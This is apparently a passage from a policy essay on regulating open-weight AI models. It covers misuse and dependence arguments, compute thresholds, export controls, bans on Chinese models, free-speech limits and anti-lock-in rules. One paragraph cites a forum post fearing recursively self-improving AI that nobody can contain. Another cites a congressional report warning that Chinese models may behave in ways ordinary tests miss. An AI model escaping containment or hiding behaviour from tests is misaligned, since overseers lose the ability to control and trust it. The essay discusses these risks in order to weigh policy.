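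Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If attempts became twice as common, the chance of a warning would rise to about 70%. But if AI also improved twice as fast, the window would shrink to 18 months and the chance would fall back to 45%. An attack would count as a warning only if investigators found out that AI had helped, which is harder when the attacker ran an open model at home.

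The assumption that damage grows step by step also fits anthrax better than a contagious disease. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so an attack twice as effective might well kill two people instead of one. With a virus, a small change can matter far more. If each infected person infects 0.8 others on average, an outbreak dies out after about five cases for every initial one. If an attacker doubled that number to 1.6 and nobody stopped the spread, the twentieth round of infections alone would contain about 12,000 cases for every initial one.

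Alexander's fallback argument is that damage from hacking would cause a ban before biology became the main danger. This is possible, but it relies on one kind of harm to warn people about another. People are used to hacking, so although it gives plenty of warning, it causes little shock. By the time a pandemic shocked every government in the world, it would be too late for many people. The evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory is mixed, which suggests there may still be time to prepare, though it doesn't show how much.

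### The cost of acting early

The Trump administration's reported retreat from restricting Chinese models in July 2026 gives some support to Alexander's claim that an early ban would fail. But politicians were more willing to discuss AI in general before a disaster than his theory would predict. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new safety rules in September, after a researcher left Anthropic over fears about AI. However, Hedlin observed later that month that surprisingly little of the debate concerned open-weight models. It focused on the leading labs, so a campaign against open models might still have found few allies.

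The value of waiting also depends on how much people gain by owning a model. If depending on a closed model is as ordinary as depending on a cloud provider, customers lose little from early restrictions on open models, and Alexander's case rests mainly on politics. But if owning a model protects them from losing access, as it would have in June 2026, each year of open releases gives them a better model to keep.

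Waiting may leave organizations that rely on open models with less protection than they expect. Alexander predicts that governments will ban open weights in a panic, and such a ban may cover models that sort invoices as well as models that help make weapons. An American hospital that keeps K3 ready in case a closed supplier fails could then be forbidden to use it. A business that accepts Alexander's forecast should therefore treat its open model as temporary protection and prepare to lose it.

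### Frontier development as the more urgent problem

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a November post on the discussion forum LessWrong, also argues against making open weights the target. Its author's main fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever more powerful AI systems until nobody can contain them. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, so restrictions on them could hurt the author's employer.

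In the post, danielms proposes that governments stop the development of frontier AI, and says this doesn't require banning open models. danielms argues that current open models are not intelligent enough, and can't work on their own for long enough, to start improving themselves, and that smaller labs couldn't use them for this either because the research takes enormous computing power. danielms doesn't expect companies to restrain themselves and so favors outside regulation, citing a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

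The point about computing power is persuasive, and Alexander changed his mind for a similar reason. He opposed OpenAI's original plan in 2016 to share its work openly, because he assumed anyone with a powerful model could become a frontier lab. He now thinks people who download a model can use it but not improve on it.

danielms also thinks the gap between open models and the leading labs is probably widening. The published measurements don't clearly show this, but they mostly compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. The post is about models that the labs keep to themselves, and Raschka also notes that labs may reach a given score privately before they release anything. The gap could therefore be growing inside the labs while it stays about the same for customers.

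A pause by the leading labs alone could eliminate the warning time that Alexander relies on. If those labs stopped and open developers carried on, the best open models would catch up within months at their recent pace. After that, new abilities might appear first in models that anyone could download. The pause would therefore have to cover open developers before they reached the level where the leading labs had stopped, and most of the leading open developers are in China.

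Even if self-improving AI is the greater danger, open models could do serious harm. Someone planning a biological attack could use a model that knows enough about viruses, even if it can't improve itself. The post gives governments a reason to deal with the leading labs first, but it does little to show that leaving open models for later is safe.

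## Which rules each argument supports

Most people in the dispute accept some regulation of AI but disagree about what should trigger it. A rule can depend on what a model can do, how much computing its training took, or where its developer is based. Other rules don't restrict model weights but make it easier to switch suppliers, which suits people who mainly worry about dependence.

In early December 2026, no American law required developers to get permission before publishing weights. An executive order that President Trump signed before the June suspension rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). The main options for regulating release are:

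| Rule | Whom it binds | Trigger | Main target | Easiest way around it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by capability | Developers | Dangerous abilities | Misuse, loss of control | Publish from another country | Voluntary in the US |
| Computing threshold | Developers | Operations used in training | Misuse, loss of control | Train more efficiently | In force in the EU and California; New York from January 2027 |
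| Ban by country of origin | Mostly government bodies and their contractors | The developer's nationality | Chinese influence and spying | Retrain and rename the model | In force for some federal uses; wider bills pending |
| Export control | Anyone who supplies foreigners | A control list or an official letter | Hostile governments | Download a published copy | In force for chips; withdrawn for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
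| Safe harbour | Developers that opt in | A request for legal protection | Shortage of future open models | Publish only weak models | Proposed |

### Testing by capability

The fear of misuse best supports testing, because tests can catch a dangerous model even if it cost little to train. Amodei's proposal would make such tests mandatory. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that the government's review should cover open-weight models and that Congress should make it permanent and mandatory. The essay also argues that a company should reduce its model's foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes the weights.

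Deciding which models to test is difficult because Hugging Face hosts far more models than any agency could examine, and a model's abilities are unknown until someone tests it. Regulators therefore want a first filter that is easy to apply, and most have chosen computing power.

### Computing thresholds

Developers can estimate how many arithmetic operations a model's training will take before they start. A common approximation is:

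training operations = 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

K3 uses 104 billion weights per token. Moonshot trained K3's predecessor, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training K3 on the same amount of text would have taken about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) for its strictest rules on models. Moonshot probably used more text for K3 and passed that threshold, but it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

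The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts free and open-source models from most of the documentation, unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. Developers of models with systemic risk must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

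California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning, must publish a safety report by the time it releases the model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed.

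None of these laws requires advance permission to publish. Their reporting duties suit the view that open models should be restricted only after harm occurs. But developers cannot see how people use private copies, so police and victims would also have to report attacks.

The 10^26 threshold is already a poor guide to capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification from someone at Anthropic that the figure includes the later stages of training, and worries that agreements based on monitoring large groups of chips will miss dangerous models trained on smaller groups. Another commenter replies that Anthropic's statement covers "most"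 models, so Fable and Mythos may have exceeded the threshold.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but training would keep getting more efficient. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in one year would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models trained less efficiently.

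Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that labs base voluntary limits partly on "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer could not get around a loss limit by training more efficiently, because loss reflects what the model has learned. But it doesn't measure what the model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability. A sensible compromise would use computing or loss to decide which developers must report to the regulator, and direct tests to decide what happens to their models.

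### Bans by country of origin

Some supporters of bans on Chinese models also argue from dependence. A joint congressional report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's open releases as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. It compares Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American telephone carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

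The comparison with cloud computing, like the one with Ethiopia's telephone network, is less convincing for a model that a company runs itself and can replace. However, the report also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. That is a good reason to keep them out of sensitive government systems, but a weaker reason to stop a shop from using K3 to write product descriptions.

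American restrictions so far mostly follow that distinction. The Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies had grown to 188, none of which could win defence contracts after June 30.

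Two bills would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would stop the federal government from using Chinese models or buying software built on them (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek. The section also covers "derivative models", which other developers have made by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging the restricted ones. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

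The derivative rule would make it harder to sell K3 to the Pentagon under another name, but the Pentagon would still have to prove where a model came from. The House report concedes that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. Procurement bans may also affect private companies, because a software firm that wants federal customers may drop Chinese models everywhere instead of maintaining two products. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts expected the DeepSeek order to have this kind of effect.

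These rules do little about misuse. They may limit American dependence on China, but they also remove cheap alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic. The House report's first group of recommendations, on building American open models, is therefore very important to the independence argument.

### Export controls

Export controls work on closed models because the developer still decides who gets access, which is no longer true once the weights are published. American export law also generally does not cover software and technology that anyone can already obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule.

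Under that rule, a company could have escaped controls on a powerful model by releasing it publicly. Regulators could close this gap, as they did in 2020 for certain computer files for making guns, which remain controlled even when someone posts them online. But no one could recall the copies once a model was posted. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than those on physical goods. An article in Just Security also predicts that controls on open models would be porous. It recommends that policymakers assess the risks of each model and choose an appropriate form of release.

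Chips are easier to control than files because a buyer cannot copy them. The Commerce Department's November rule also covers remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes this as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits through data centres in third countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify the end users. A company can still hide its identity by using a middleman. The rule mainly suits people who fear that China's government will train more powerful models.

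### Whether weights count as speech

A rule against publishing weights could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech in the US Constitution. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Lawfare recounts the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to share an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission under its export rules. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional.

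Nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion weights the way people read source code, which is a good reason for courts to treat weights as closer to a machine than a book. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even so, it classifies limits on open release as prior restraints, so a government might have trouble defending them in court.

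A model's answers have a stronger claim to protection. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. On this view, a user could challenge a ban on K3 as a ban on receiving ideas from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to submit a written request before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them.

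In January 2025, however, the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. It accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. That reasoning would apply to DeepSeek's own app, but it applies poorly to K3 running on an American company's servers, because Moonshot receives no data from them. A ban on government use is much less likely to be struck down, because agencies generally choose their own software.

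Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In older film censorship cases, these protections required the censor to meet a short deadline, the government to justify any refusal, and the courts to rule quickly. A similar deadline would stop a regulator from blocking a model by never finishing the tests.

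Milder rules carry some legal risk too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may also violate the First Amendment. They describe California as an early test case.

### Rewards for openness

Governments can also encourage companies to publish weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, or conditional exemption from liability, under antitrust law for the leading AI labs, which want an exemption so that they can cooperate against threats such as Chinese distillation. In return, labs that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

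This condition fits the independence argument unusually well, because owning K3 does not guarantee that anyone will publish a successor, and a company could plan around a publication schedule. But the law would have to specify how far behind the frontier the published models could be, or labs could meet the condition by publishing weak ones. The condition would also have no effect on a lab that did not want the exemption.

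The reward needed depends on what the developer gives up. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies this as a game between two companies. A "generalist" builds a model and decides how open to make it, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use). A "specialist" then adapts the model to a particular field, and the two companies share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of openness and imposes a cost on models that fall short. The EU AI Act similarly spares open-source developers some of its duties.

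When a generalist opens its model, it loses some revenue and has to pay for the release, but its reputation improves and it spends less on hosting. It would rather keep the model closed when:

penalty < required openness × (lost revenue share + release cost − reputation gain − hosting savings)

For example, suppose full openness would cost the generalist $60 million in lost revenue and $40 million in release costs, but bring it $10 million in reputation and $5 million in hosting savings, for a net cost of $85 million. If the regulator requires an openness of 0.5, complying costs $42.5 million, so a $50 million penalty is enough to make the generalist comply. If the regulator raises the requirement to 0.8, complying costs $68 million. The generalist would then pay the penalty and keep the model closed, so the stricter rule would produce less openness. This example assumes that the companies'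 total revenue and how they divide it stay the same.

Qiu and colleagues find that regulation can benefit both companies when the original model is weak, because the specialist can improve it a great deal. When the model is already strong, openness mostly moves money from the generalist to the specialist. A penalty that does not change the generalist's decision leaves both companies worse off. If the penalty and the required openness are both very high, the generalist withdraws from the market.

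The game leaves out safety risks and assumes that more openness is generally good, so it cannot show whether a dangerous model should be public. It also includes only one generalist, so it misses the possibility that a company may publish a strong model to hurt a rival. Still, it suggests that a small exemption from paperwork will rarely persuade a company to publish its best model. Customers would get more open models where they can already replace a model easily, but few where they depend on a supplier.

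### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, supports open weights but would let governments block a release in rare cases. In *Responsibility follows control*, a post on the blog dri.es, he argues that each legal duty should fall on whoever can still prevent the harm. Developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release. Websites that distribute models would have to show where files came from, product builders would be responsible for what the AI can access, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

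He compares this to road safety, where each rule applies to someone who had a chance to prevent an accident. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many American states a bar that serves an obviously drunk customer can be liable for a later crash.

Before blocking a model, he says, a government should have clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

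1. Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of moving access to another country or website?

He defines catastrophic harm as mass deaths or something comparably serious, which excludes ordinary fraud and product failures. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard, but he expected that one eventually would.

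Duties on product builders help with accidents but do much less against an attacker who runs a model at home, because the attacker is then also the product builder and can give the AI whatever access it needs. Buytaert recognises that the developer's decision to publish is then the last point at which anyone else has control.

Buytaert's second question is weak when several countries could publish equally dangerous models, because every government could refuse to act on the grounds that another country would publish one anyway. His test therefore works best for a model that is clearly ahead of the others, or when governments agree to block releases together. It also requires evidence that only thorough testing can provide, so someone who accepts the test has a good reason to support mandatory testing of the most capable models.

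### One model under three regimes

Suppose a startup in Chicago wants to publish a model called Juniper in 2027. Juniper uses 100 billion weights per token, and the startup trained it on 40 trillion tokens, which took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Much of the training text was K3's answers. After hostile retraining, Juniper is about as good at cyberattacks as GLM-5.3, but it helps beginners with dangerous biology far more than any model they can already download.

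Juniper was trained with more than 10^25 operations, so it loses the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The startup has to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks, but it can publish without waiting for approval. If the Commission later concludes that Juniper is dangerous, it can order the startup to withdraw the model, but anyone who had already downloaded it, whether a hospital in Lyon or a terrorist, would still have a copy. California's law would not apply because Juniper falls below its threshold.

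Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using Juniper if the model counted as substantially derived from K3. The startup could still publish the model, and anyone else could still download it. This would be true even if Juniper had no knowledge of biology, because the rule depends only on the model's origin.

Under a mandatory capability test followed by Buytaert's two questions, Juniper's hacking ability would not justify blocking it, because GLM-5.3 is already public. Its biological ability might, depending on how soon another developer would publish something similar.

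Suppose that a similar model would be released in six months, and that a public model like Juniper creates a 2% chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Delaying Juniper by six months would lower the chance of an attack by about one percentage point, saving 1,000 lives on average. The hospital would have to use K3 or a closed model in the meantime, but the delay would be worth it if these numbers were well supported. If the similar model were due in a week instead, the delay would save fewer than 40 lives on average, and the case for blocking Juniper would be much weaker.

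Only the third regime deals with the danger before the weights are public. It is also the only one that could leave the hospital without Juniper, so a government that chose it would have more reason to protect customers of closed models in other ways.

### Rules that reduce dependence

The EU has passed laws to reduce dependence on cloud providers. If closed models create the same kind of dependence, the comparison supports similar rules for AI developers.

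| Rule | Whom it binds | Trigger | Dependence it addresses | Weakness or way around it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching and portability | Cloud and online software providers | A customer decides to leave | Lock-in | The model stays with the supplier | In force in the EU |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | Financial firms and their most important technology suppliers | Use in important services; official designation | Many banks failing together | A developer may supply banks indirectly through a cloud provider | In force in the EU |
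| Notice before withdrawal | Developers | A planned withdrawal or major change | Sudden loss of a model | The developer makes the model worse without withdrawing it | Mostly left to contracts |
| Public computing or models | Governments that fund them | A decision to spend | Reliance on a few private companies | Governments let the models fall behind | Various public projects |

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers leave a cloud service with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers cannot charge for the move, including for taking data out. The law probably covers many AI services, although it has no special rules for models.

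If a French retailer stops using a closed model under this law, it can take its own data, which may include its requests and the model's answers. It cannot take the weights, because the law excludes the provider's trade secrets. Lawmakers could make switching easier by requiring common formats for instructions, tool settings and conversation records, though the retailer would still have to test the new model.

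Financial firms have stricter rules. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to prepare exit plans for technology that supports their important work. European regulators can also designate suppliers as critical and inspect them. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators could add model developers once enough banks depend on them. Even before then, an exit plan with a tested second supplier protects a bank from problems at a single developer, and it doesn't require anyone to publish weights.

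A notice rule would similarly help when a developer retires a model or changes what it will help with. Six months would give most customers time to test a replacement. The rule would need a safety exception, since a developer that discovers its model can help make a weapon should not have to keep selling it for six months. It should also cover major changes, or a developer could avoid giving notice by keeping an old model available but making it much less useful.

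Governments can also pay for computing power or train models themselves. A public data centre still needs a model to run, so a government could train its own and offer it as a service without releasing the weights. In September 2025, public institutions in Switzerland instead released the weights, data and code of their Apertus models. A strict ban on open weights would prevent such releases unless it exempted less capable models.

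For ordinary business risks, these rules could replace much of the protection that open weights offer. They make it easier to leave a supplier that raises its prices, and they reduce the harm from sudden changes. They do less to keep prices down, since a right to leave helps little if every alternative is equally expensive.

### When a government orders the cut-off

A government order overrides rules for suppliers just as it overrides their contracts. A 2019 EU law, for example, made online marketplaces give business users 30 days' notice before ending their accounts, but waived the notice when another law required faster action. A notice rule for AI models would need the same exception, and that exception would have covered the suspension of Fable 5.

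Placing copies with several hosts would not solve this either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the June order ended the licence requirement for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). "Reexport" means sending an American item from one foreign country to another, so under the order a French host with a private copy of Fable 5 could still have needed American permission to share it with a customer in Germany.

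The same problem affects escrow, in which a neutral company stores a copy of the weights and gives it to customers if the developer stops serving them. Escrow could work well if the developer went bankrupt. But an American escrow company would have to obey an American order, and the developer might need a licence to deposit the weights with a foreign company.

Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the government's power. It could require officials to give reasons for an order, target only the dangerous function, give customers time to switch unless the danger is immediate, and defend the order in court within days. These limits would have helped in June, when an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone. They would also protect users of open models, since an American ban on K3 would have to meet the same requirements.

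Foreign customers would benefit less, because Congress could change the law and has little reason to put a French bank's interests ahead of American security. The bank would still need a capable European supplier or its own copy of an open-weight model. If governments block the most dangerous open releases, that copy may be somewhat weaker than the best closed model, but the bank can prepare for the difference.
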